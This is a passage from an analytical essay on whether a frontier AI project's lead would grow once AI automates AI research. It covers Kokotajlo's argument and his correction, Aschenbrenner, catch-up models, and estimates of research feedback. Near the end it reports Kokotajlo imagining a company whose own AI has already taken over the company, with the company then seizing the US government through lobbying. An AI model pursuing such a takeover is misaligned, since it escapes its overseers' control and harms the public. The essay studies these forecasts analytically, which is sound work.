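The value of the companies' own secrets is harder to judge. Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to the best models, and suggested that they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replied that many academics work on the wrong things, and that the rest don't know which problems matter because they can't see what companies have learned in private. If so, hoarding already keeps capable people behind. But if Bradbury is right, academics lack chips more than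 secrets, and a company with millions of automated researchers would run short of chips too.

### Why a lead of months might be enough

Kokotajlo used military history to estimate how large a lead a project would need. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could defeat planes built 30 years earlier until it ran out of ammunition. Kokotajlo concluded that at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give as large an advantage as 30 years did.

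No country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo recalls that England passed laws to keep its new machinery at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thinks an AI company could do better, because knowledge can escape from far fewer people and places in a company than in a whole economy. The company would also have to keep its secrets for months or a few years, not decades. Research might go 10 or 100 times faster, but leaks and spying would not, because they would still depend on ordinary people and institutions. A secret kept for one year would then cover 10 or 100 years of progress at the normal pace.

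Kokotajlo made the same point about money, arguing that investors would not demand profits 10 or 100 times sooner just because research had sped up. His example was DeepMind, which in 2019 was losing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year. He thought a leading project could run on money from investors or government for about five years without selling its best work.

Rivals could respond by pooling their research. Kokotajlo expects this to be harder than organizing a trade embargo, since AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. Even a successful coalition would be one more project, and it might be the one that gets ahead.

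The essay's closing scenario contains a mistake or a hidden assumption. The leader starts a year ahead, and leaks and sales narrow this to six months, which Kokotajlo equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. His figures require progress at 30 to 300 times the old pace. At 10 to 100 times the old pace, six months is worth 5 to 50 years, and much of that range falls short of his own 30-year standard.

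Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that some project would gain a decisive strategic advantage this way. He later withdrew the claim that the lead would grow in time as well as in capability, but his estimate of how long a lead has to be does not depend on that claim.

Aschenbrenner reaches similar numbers in *Situational Awareness*, in a chapter on competition with China. He uses the example of the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with equipment 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost tens of thousands. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of "mere months" might be. Both analogies leave out a step. The coalition had already built its tanks and guided bombs, while a project with better AI would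 still have to turn that AI into a military advantage. Aschenbrenner replies that hacking might be enough by itself, and that robot factories would follow.

### Would companies really keep their best models to themselves?

AI companies already keep some systems hidden for a while before releasing them. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) gives the example of an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the world's most prestigious mathematics competition months before the company planned to release it. Delaney and Acharya regard these systems as both America's greatest technological advantage and a serious vulnerability.

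AI is an increasingly integral part of research at the leading AI companies, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). Mink, in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, reports that OpenAI's coding agents now run for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers. Running time is a poor measure of research, because an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful. Mink argues that early access to new models and large budgets for running them could add up to a growing advantage, although with costs and limits.

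For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics and five came from other companies or nonprofits. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release and six thought it would depend on the company or the government.

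The most common reason interviewees gave for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. In ten interviews, they mentioned the shortage of computing power, because chips that serve customers cannot run research at the same time. One former employee of a frontier company guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. Six people raised security, including the risk of distillation. One PhD student expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and sell smaller models distilled from it. That would let the leader earn money without exposing its best system and resolve most of the conflict between the third and fourth steps of the argument.

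Money was also the main reason interviewees gave for expecting companies to release their systems. A startup founder thought that researchers overrate secrecy because they think about superintelligence, while companies have to raise "another $20 billion every year" and show investors growing revenue. The $20 billion is far more than DeepMind lost in 2019, and needing to raise it weakens Kokotajlo's claim that a leader could afford secrecy. The possibility that the government would step in came up in seven interviews. One frontier-company researcher expected the FBI to raid a company that tried to keep such a system to itself.

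The study is better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues found many of their interviewees by searching for people who had written about self-improving AI, or through referrals and contacts from an AI safety program. One author identified the themes alone, and an AI model sorted the answers into categories. The interviewees were also guessing about decisions that most of them will not make.

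### "Could only grow"

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) contains the strongest wording of the argument, in its summary of three schools of expert opinion. One of these, the "dominance doctrine", holds that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI will be able to overpower everyone else. In the paper's account of this doctrine, once AI does most AI research, any gap between the leader and the others "could only grow over time", and at an ever faster rate, so even a small lead would become insurmountable. On this view, if chips or energy ran short, AI could help design better chips and produce them faster.

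Most of the people cited for this view are more cautious than those who cite them. Amodei raised "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead would become durable because AI can help make smarter AI, but said it was unclear whether the lead would last. He was also describing a lead that the United States and its allies would gain by denying China millions of chips. Such a lead does not depend on secrecy and could survive the publication of every algorithm. Aschenbrenner hedged too. Anthropic came closest to this view in a pitch to investors, where it predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles, though such pitches tend to overstate. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about five months behind the American models, so no one was out of reach yet, but the later cycles had barely begun.

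### Tools that improved tools

AI would not be the first technology to help with its own development. Engineers have long used one generation of computers to design the next. Computers also helped with weapons research, and one of the first jobs of ENIAC, an American machine completed in 1945, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Computing power grew exponentially for decades, and some firms, above all IBM, dominated the industry for years at a time. But none left its rivals permanently behind. Manufacturers sold their machines to almost anyone who could pay, so a better computer soon helped competitors design their own.

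A closer precedent is the laboratory of the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, which set out to improve its own tools. Engelbart proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and then led a skilled team that did so for years. In 1968 the team showed about 1,000 computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson described on Overcoming Bias an imaginary company, UberTool, whose staff keep using their tools to make better ones until they can more or less take over the world. Hanson thought Engelbart had come nearest to trying this, and asked in *Friendly Teams*, also on Overcoming Bias, whether Engelbart's team did not have ideal conditions for an UberTool.

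Engelbart had the right technology and understood it years before most people, but his team did not pull far ahead of the rest of the industry. This should lower our confidence that a self-improving project will pull ahead just because its tools help it build better tools. But it is only a partial test. Engelbart's computers helped people write and communicate, but people still had to come up with the ideas, so each improvement sped up a small part of the work. His team also demonstrated its inventions in public, which a hidden leader would not do.

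### What would have to be true

A hidden lead will keep growing only if AI research keeps speeding up as the easy discoveries run out. Aschenbrenner thinks this is likely, but adds that even if it doesn't happen, a millionfold increase in research effort could produce an enormous burst of progress before fading. In that case, the lead would grow for a time and then stop growing.

Aschenbrenner's case for a growing lead also requires the companies to prevent leaks first, and he was pessimistic about that. In 2024 he thought American companies' security was so poor that China would be able to steal their key algorithms, and that the essentials could be explained in a one-hour call. He rejects the idea, which Gilli and Gilli apply to fighter jets, that a rival would lack the practical skill to use what it stole. A rival that stole the automated researcher itself could start its own intelligence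 explosion.

The leader must then keep control of its AI, which the dominance doctrine assumes it will, and continue its research without pausing. Aschenbrenner himself wants the United States to be ready to give up part of its lead for safety, perhaps by pausing for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. If AI were making research ten times faster, that pause would mean giving up five years of progress at the normal rate.

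Finally, the lead will grow only if the follower doesn't automate its own research too soon. If the leader's explosion takes a year, as Aschenbrenner's forecast allows, a rival six months behind will automate its research halfway through. By then, a leader whose research runs 10 times faster will have made five years of normal progress since automating. How long the follower takes to make the same progress depends on whether it gets the same speed-up.

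## The reply: a lead can grow in capability and not in time

If the follower gets the same speed-up when it reaches the same point, it will progress from there as fast as the leader did. The leader's lead in capability may by then be ten times what it was before it automated its research, even though its lead in time is no longer than before. Kokotajlo overlooked this in his 2019 essay.

### Kokotajlo's correction

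In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo still thinks that leads of a few months to three years are common and that such a lead would probably be enough to dominate the world. But he withdraws his argument that the leader would keep such a lead for several years while progress sped up.

Kokotajlo had weighed leaks and lost sales against hoarding and a leader's other advantages, such as lobbying for rules that hold back competitors and attracting talent and investors more easily. The balance seemed to favor the leader, but he had left out the effect of faster progress. If everyone finds ideas ten times as fast, an advantage of 100 ideas lasts a tenth as long, and a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead. He had counted the lead in ideas and then treated it as a lead in years. Many people criticized this part of the essay when it came out,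 but as far as he could tell, none caught the mistake.

He explains it with a toy model in which projects share or hoard their ideas, as in the earlier example of ten projects. This time, a project discovers ideas at a rate proportional to the number it can use.

If every project keeps everything secret, the leader discovers new ideas faster because it already has more of them. Its lead in ideas grows, but its lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a highway on-ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first.

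Now suppose the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research. This is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and supplies 90% of the front car's acceleration. The front car still pulls slightly further ahead in distance, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply because the rear car is now much faster. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead through such a speed-up would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

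### From 100 ideas to 1,000

The arithmetic is easier if research speeds up in a single jump rather than smoothly. Suppose the leader is 100 ideas ahead and both sides find 50 a year, so the follower is two years behind. The leader then reaches the threshold at which it can automate its research, and starts finding 500 ideas a year. The follower, still finding 50 a year, reaches the same threshold two years later, when the leader is 1,000 ideas ahead. The follower then automates too and finds 500 ideas a year, so those 1,000 ideas still amount to a two-year lead.

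The table counts ideas from the follower's starting position.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Lead in ideas | Catch-up time if the follower never speeds up | Actual catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 600 | 50 | 550 | 11 years | 2 years |
| 2, just before the follower automates | 1,100 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 years | 2 years |
| 3 | 1,600 | 600 | 1,000 | 2 years | 2 years |

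The capability lead has grown tenfold, but the actual catch-up time has stayed at two years. A forecast of that time based on the follower's current pace would have been badly wrong, and most wrong at the end of year 2, just before it suddenly dropped from 20 years to two.

The leader still has 1,000 ideas that the follower lacks, and for two years it was the only project with automated research. Whether it could do anything decisive in those two years is a separate question from whether its lead would grow to three or four.

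### The general rule

The result doesn't depend on these numbers. If each project's rate of progress depends only on the level it has reached, and both projects follow the same rule, then the follower repeats the leader's path after a fixed delay, *d*, however strongly progress compounds. Compounding by itself therefore cannot lengthen a lead in time.

Faster progress can increase the leader's capability relative to the follower's even if the delay between them stays the same, because more progress fits into that delay. Under steady exponential growth at rate *g*, with the follower a time *d* behind, the leader's capability is always *e*^(*gd*) times the follower's. If capability doubles every year and the follower is six months behind, the leader stays about 1.4 times as capable. If both projects speed up to ten doublings a year with the same delay, the ratio becomes 32. The ratio rises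 while growth is speeding up and stops rising once growth is steady again.

Sicherl (1987), in *A New Measure of Disparities in Development*, used the formula in reverse to express inequality in years, dividing the natural logarithm of the ratio by the growth rate. In one example, men's average wage in 1976 was 37% higher than women's, and men had earned the women's 1976 wage in 1969, seven years earlier. That lag implies growth of about 4.5% a year. Had both wages been growing at 9%, the same 37% gap would have been a lag of only three and a half years, although women would have been no nearer to equal pay. Sicherl also points out that the time to catch up depends on the follower's future growth, so policy can still change it.

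The ratio between the leader and the follower keeps growing only if growth accelerates, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) illustrates this with national economies. If American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio will still be eight in a century. But if an economy grows faster the bigger it gets, the American economy will pull away.

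Forethought illustrates this with a hyperbola, a curve that would reach infinity on a finite date. The leader is 1 + *d*/*T* times as big as the follower, where *d* is the follower's delay and *T* is the time the leader has left before that date. With a six-month delay, the leader is 10% bigger with five years to go, twice as big with six months to go and seven times as big with one month to go. The follower stays six months behind throughout. Nothing real grows to infinity, so the growth rate must eventually stop rising, and the ratio will then stop rising too.

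A commenter on Kokotajlo's review raised the possibility that ideas get harder to find. Kokotajlo believes they do, but doubted that this made much difference to the model. By the rule above, the leader reaches the hard ideas first and slows down first, so the ratio shrinks. The follower then slows down at the same point, and the delay stays the same.

### What would change the catch-up time

A real follower won't repeat the leader's path exactly. This table shows the position at year 3 after changing one assumption of the 100-ideas example at a time.

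| The follower ... | Lead in ideas | Catch-up time | After year 3, catch-up time ... |
|---|---|---|---|
| repeats the leader's path | 1,000 | 2 years | stays the same |
| hears that automation works and manages it six months sooner | 775 | 1.55 years | stays the same |
| also gets 100 of the leader's ideas a year after automating | 900 | 1.5 years | shrinks |
| cannot automate for an extra year | 1,450 | 2.9 years | stays the same |
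| has fewer chips and finds only 250 ideas a year after automating | 1,250 | 5 years | grows by a year every year |

The follower that has to wait an extra year is further behind in ideas than the one with fewer chips, but catches up about two years sooner.

Shared ideas shorten the catch-up time, and Kokotajlo's wind is the extreme case. Suppose that after the speed-up both projects can use 450 public ideas a year, while the leader finds another 50 of its own and the follower 40. A leader that started 100 ideas ahead, which was a two-year lead before the speed-up, will be 120 ahead after two years. The follower could then cover those 120 ideas in three months.

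Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that learns directly from the leader. The follower starts six months behind, does some research of its own and also closes about a tenth of the capability gap every month by picking up the leader's methods. If the leader stopped work, the follower would need 12 months to draw level, twice the original lag, because it would have less to learn as it got closer and would have to rely on its own much slower research. Learning from the leader accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Gan did not measure that figure but derived it from the lag and catch-up time in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In a simpler version of the model, it is 58% if the assumed lag is eight months and 94% if the lag is four. If the figure is even roughly right, a leader that could stop its methods from spreading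 would gain a lot of time.

**More chips** for the leader can make a lead grow in time as well as in capability, as in the last row of the table. Some evidence suggests that chips matter more than secrets at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) attributes 80 to 90% of the performance differences at the frontier to the computing power that developers used in training, based on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The training compute of the top models grew about 5,000-fold over that period, while improvements in methods that the whole field shared were worth a factor of 7.5. The paper did find that some companies get much more out of their chips than others, but mainly with smaller models.

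These results come mostly from one benchmark, and the data end before AI was doing much AI research. A leader with millions of automated researchers might find methods worth far more than a factor of 7.5. But if the pattern holds, a company with a secret method won't stay ahead for long unless it also has more chips than its rivals.

Chips shorten the lead when the follower has them. In Gan's model, a follower with as many chips as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Kokotajlo noticed the same problem in 2025, while discussing *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on LessWrong with Tom Davidson, who wrote the essay for Forethought. Kokotajlo started to describe a scenario in which Israel had a six-month lead and 5% of the world's computing power, while the United States had more than ten times as much. He dropped it when he realized that the United States would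 catch up quite fast.

When both sides' stocks of chips are growing, a lead can shrink in time even if it stays the same in capability. Gan considers a treaty under which both countries stop improving their AI but keep installing chips, with computing power doubling every six months. The treaty freezes the capability lead, but the time the follower would need to close it after breaking the treaty falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. In the 100-ideas example, by contrast, the capability lead grew and the time needed to close it stayed the same.

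**Keeping the follower below the threshold** lengthens the catch-up time for as long as it works. In the 100-ideas example, each extra year of waiting adds almost 11 months to the catch-up time, and if the follower could never automate, it would grow by nine years every year. Forethought suggests ways a leading company might try this, such as buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favorable regulation or sabotaging its rivals' projects. Governments can do it with export controls. None of these comes from compounding, and most are hard to do secretly, since a company buying most of the world's chips will attract attention.

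**Learning that a method works** shortens the catch-up time even if the follower learns nothing else. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing that performance improved as the model used more computing power on a question. Forethought thinks the announcement alone made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Rivals learned which direction to work in, as they had from the Bravo test. A leader that announces nothing denies its rivals that help. In the table, the help is worth about five months.

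### Leaks at human speed

Kokotajlo's correction assumes that everything speeds up together, but he had argued in 2019 that leaks would not speed up. When a commenter on the review raised this point again, he agreed. He thought slow leaks "probably" made a decisive strategic advantage more likely with AI than in the past, but he wasn't sure they would be enough to offset the automatic shrinking of leads.

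He was more confident by the 2025 LessWrong discussion. He argued that reverse engineering would also be too slow. If one country's research ran at 100 times the normal pace, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. He thought leaks might even become rarer, because once AI did all the research, no people would know the important secrets. He also expected AI systems to be easier to keep from leaking than a whole industry of people.

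Davidson asked why copying should speed up less than inventing, since someone who copies a product starts with clues and can also use AI to follow them up. Kokotajlo had been picturing a follower with only human engineers, while Davidson had been picturing one whose AI was perhaps six months behind the leader's.

They then took a fixed six-month lag for granted and argued about how large a gap in capability it would produce. Kokotajlo noted that in *AI 2027*, when the leader's research speed-up reaches 100, a project six months behind doesn't yet have AI as good at research as the best people. Davidson put the gap at about a millionfold in effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency. He thought this might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers who were also much smarter and thought four times as fast. He accepted that a follower so far behind might well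 be too slow at copying, at least until the leader's burst of progress ended.

Slow leaks increase the leader's capability lead more than its lead in time. Suppose every idea reaches the follower exactly one year after the leader finds it, however fast research is going. The follower's knowledge would never be more than a year out of date. But the leader finds 50 ideas a year before it automates research and 500 a year afterward, so its lead would grow from 50 ideas to 500. If leaks also sped up tenfold, ideas would reach the follower in about five weeks and the lead would return to 50 ideas.

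### Does the lead in ideas matter more?

Another commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* asked whether the ability to dominate would depend on the lead in ideas rather than time. "Maybe", Kokotajlo replied, calling his own model "a bit janky". He had expressed the necessary lead in years, then assumed it would shrink as progress sped up, which is an indirect way of measuring it in ideas. He thought historical data might settle the question if they showed that the number of years by which a country needed to lead had fallen in step with the rise in ideas per year.

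If ideas are what matter, the correction weakens the leader's position only a little when every project keeps its secrets, because the leader's advantage in ideas still grows. The effect is large when most progress is public. In the wind example, the leader gained 20 more ideas than the follower over two years, but both gained nearly 1,000. The important question is therefore what share of its progress the leader makes itself.

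Kokotajlo thought the correction mattered more than some of his readers did. When one told him that the flaw left the essay's core claim standing, Kokotajlo agreed that a gradual takeoff could still produce a dominant project, but said the corrected argument led to "something close to the opposite conclusion". The more widely progress is distributed, the more a faster pace works against any one project dominating.

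He also guessed, without offering a calculation, that if one company were doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. The wind example gives some idea of the effect. If the leader found 150 of its 500 ideas a year itself instead of 50, with the other 350 public, then after two years it would be 320 ideas ahead instead of 120, and ten months ahead instead of three. Its lead in ideas would have more than tripled, even though its lead in time would still have fallen by more than half.

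### Companies and countries

Paul Christiano's main objection to the 2019 essay was that a company doing 30% of the research couldn't afford to keep the results to itself. He had argued before that selling technology usually earns more than hoarding it. A company that refused to sell would have less money to spend on chips and on access to other companies' discoveries, and would eventually have fewer ideas than its competitors. Christiano thought AI projects could get by in 2019 while selling very little because they weren't yet making much of value. Once they were, he expected those that traded to grow far faster than those that hoarded. A project that wanted more computing power than everyone else combined would need such a large share of the world's spending that it would be more like a coalition of states than a company.

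Christiano did not extend this objection to states. As Kokotajlo quotes him in the review, he "totally" agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and he expected this to take less and less time as progress accelerated. A state does not have to sell its discoveries to pay for more research. Kokotajlo had suggested that it could tax an economy booming on publicly available AI and spend the money on a secret project that sold nothing.

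This narrows the disagreement a good deal, but Kokotajlo still thought a company could take control. He pointed out that small groups have often taken control of large ones. He imagined a company that used AI to get much better at lobbying and activism, and took over the US government that way rather than by war. He usually also imagined that the company's own AI had already taken over the company.

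By 2025 Kokotajlo thought that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world economically if it had a head start of years, or maybe only months, and nobody attacked or blockaded it. He thought a single company might too. Davidson found this plausible but was less sure, partly because the leader would need other companies' help. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, could turn down a bad offer, wait six months and deal with the follower instead. Kokotajlo replied that the leader might buy ASML, steal its data or go directly to its suppliers. Davidson expected that going around ASML would take many months, which could use up all of a six-month lead.

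## Does AI-driven research compound or meet bottlenecks?

A six-month lead can mean a modest or an enormous gap in capability. If automation tripled the speed of the leader's research and that speed then held steady, six months would equal a year and a half of normal progress. If research kept speeding up, six months might equal decades. Which is more likely depends on whether AI adds to the research workforce faster than research gets harder.

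### The dividing line

In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson reduce this question to one number, *r*, which is how many times software capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. An improvement counts as a doubling if it yields as much extra thinking as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips.

Their toy example starts with a project whose chips can run one automated researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, two researchers need three months for the second and four researchers need 4.5 months for the third, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the second doubling instead takes three papers and the third takes 4.5, the second takes 1.5 months and the third about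 1.1, so progress accelerates even though each doubling requires more papers than the last.

In general, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, and twice as many researchers share the work. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last, so doublings slow down if *r* is below 1 and speed up if it is above 1. The table assumes that AI does all the research, the stock of chips is fixed and the first doubling takes a month.

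| *r* | Each doubling takes | Time to improve 32-fold | Time to improve 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long as the last | 2.5 years | 84 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 10 months | 4.4 years |
| 1 | the same time | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 18% less time | 3.5 months | 4.8 months |
| 2 | 29% less time | 2.8 months | 3.3 months |

Even when *r* is below 1, the leader gets a burst of progress before slowing down. Eth and Davidson think the best AI systems now improve roughly 30-fold in a year, partly through more and better chips. The leader would get that gain from software alone, starting from AI that could already do all its own research.

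A follower that repeats the leader's path stays six months behind whatever the value of *r*, but the gap in capability depends heavily on *r*. When the follower automates, the leader's software will be 7 times as capable as the follower's if *r* is 0.5, 14 times if it is 0.7 and 64 times if it is 1. At 1.4 the formula has no finite answer, because infinitely many doublings fit into less than six months. In reality *r* would fall toward zero as the software approached the physical limits of the chips. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect those limits to lie just above human ability.

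### What the data say about *r*

We can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software improves with how fast the human effort behind it grows. The research group Epoch AI did this for image recognition, measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. For subjects further from today's AI, its central estimates were 0.8 (computer chess), 1.1 (linear programming), 1.6 (how much data game-playing systems need) and 3.5 (programs that solve logic problems).

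Eth and Davidson adjust these figures by judgment. The combined effect of better training methods and other improvements, such as ways to make a model think faster, might double *r*. New abilities, which efficiency measures mostly don't capture, might double it again, bringing their best guess to about 1 to 4. They then cut it to about 0.5 to 2, because the data come from years when researchers had a growing supply of chips, while their scenario holds chips fixed. RAND has since used their figures to model when a leader pulls away.

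In the table, that final range runs from 84 years to just over three months for a thousandfold improvement. The adjustments are as large as the differences they are meant to settle, and even the unadjusted range for image recognition includes 1. Eth and Davidson call self-accelerating progress "at least decently likely", which seems about as much as the data can support.

### Experiments need chips

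The cut for fixed chips is the most disputed step. It accounts for the bottleneck Aschenbrenner considered most important, which is that automated researchers would have to share the same computing power for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs 10%. It also reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If better algorithms came mainly from this growth, the historical estimates of *r* attribute to researchers progress that came from more computing power.

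Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Like Aschenbrenner, Eth and Davidson also expect automated researchers to waste less computing power, for example by stopping a run as soon as the answer is clear.

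AI research agents can improve without a new model. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used an AI agent to rewrite the code that controls how a research agent searches for solutions and manages its memory. The underlying language models stayed the same, and every version had the same budget. In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. On four benchmarks that were not used to select it, the final version matched or beat an agent that engineers had developed over two years.

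But the same human-built agent proposed all 99 rewrites, so the run shows repeated improvement rather than compounding. When Srikanth and colleagues used an improved agent to do the rewriting, it also found improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was a better rewriter than the original agent.

The strongest evidence that chips matter comes from a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss. It found that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for the main phase of training by a factor of 2.5 a year for frontier-scale models, but only 1.5 for small ones. Some algorithms may be useful only at large scale. If so, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would eventually run out of improvements they could use. Alternatively, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected more chips,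 and would otherwise have found different ones.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labor can replace the computing used in experiments, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies test this by giving randomly chosen teams extra staff or chips. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both.

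OpenAI's researchers have uses for spare chips. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to Astra-class training fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI reported that work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. The company thinks computing power may become a more important constraint as other constraints ease.

### How strong is the loop today?

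Eth and Davidson's *r* applies to a world where AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the partial help AI gives now is enough for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up without more people or chips.

In their calculation, tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points to Epoch AI's capability index. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year recently, so another tripling of efficiency should take another tripling of effort. The feedback loop therefore sustains itself if 7 extra points make AI useful enough to triple research effort, which is about 15% more effort for each point.

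Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is probably too high. If AI has multiplied research effort by closer to 1.75, Redwood Research's estimate for overall progress, the gain is under 4% per point.

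A loop below the threshold can still speed up research a lot. At 9% a point, each unit of progress from new staff or chips leads to about 0.6 of a further unit, which leads to another 0.35 or so, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 units. In this model, AI could eventually more than double the pace of progress without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration.

The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising. Their model doesn't rule out crossing the threshold soon. Even if that happened, the acceleration might be brief. If two processes each use half the computing power in training and AI improves only one of them, it can at most halve the total computing power needed. The acceleration might also be confined to tasks with easily checked answers, such as coding and mathematics. A leader might then pull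 far ahead in research ability while gaining much less in the skills needed to turn that ability into money or power.

### Delay and growing difficulty

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) describes the threshold with a reproduction number like the one used for epidemics. AI research amplifies itself if each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, just as an outbreak grows if each patient infects more than one other person. The number is χ*a*/σ, where *a* is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and training to reach the next system, and σ is how quickly research gets harder.

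More money or staff speeds up research but doesn't change the reproduction number, because the project also reaches the harder problems sooner. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that a project has crossed the threshold. A project that has just crossed it will look ordinary for a while, perhaps even to its own managers.

Delay also leaves the threshold unchanged, but it limits how fast gains can be amplified. A discovery speeds up later research only once it is part of a working system, and training a new model can take months. However much research the project does, a gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle. If that number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, an extra gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. With three-month cycles, it can grow at most about fivefold.

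Eth and Davidson expect companies to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could finish in a third of the time and use the remaining factor of 10 to build a more powerful model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

Growing difficulty can end the amplification. In Burtsev's model, each research paradigm has a limit, and σ rises without bound as AI approaches it, so the reproduction number must eventually fall below 1 unless a breakthrough moves the limit. In an illustrative run without feedback, AI takes 72 years to go from human level to superintelligence. Weak feedback that never crosses the threshold shortens this to 53 years, and the strongest feedback to under six months. Nobody has measured the feedback strengths, so Burtsev chose values that show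 different patterns, and the results are not forecasts.

In this model, secrecy can stop a leader's progress from amplifying itself. Several laboratories can be above the threshold together even if each is below it alone. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 further improvements at home and 0.5 at the other. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.2. If one stops sharing but continues to learn from the other, the number falls to 0.7, because its improvements no longer lead to improvements at the rival that it could learn from in turn. The laboratory that stopped sharing may still get further ahead, but neither laboratory's progress amplifies itself. A leader can keep its discoveries secret and still have self-amplifying progress only if its own number is above 1.

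### Faster tasks

Companies have begun to publish measurements of how much AI helps their research. Many of these measurements cover single tasks, which makes them the least informative about overall progress.

According to OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by task. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but, as Udinmwen notes, failed 75% of the time at writing code for running models. In the six months to July, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents produced.

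Anthropic has compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

Both companies' figures are rising quickly, but a researcher's job includes the tasks AI fails at. If AI did half the job instantly and didn't help with the rest, the researcher would be only twice as fast.

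### More productive researchers

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the figure counts lines of code without regard to quality. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

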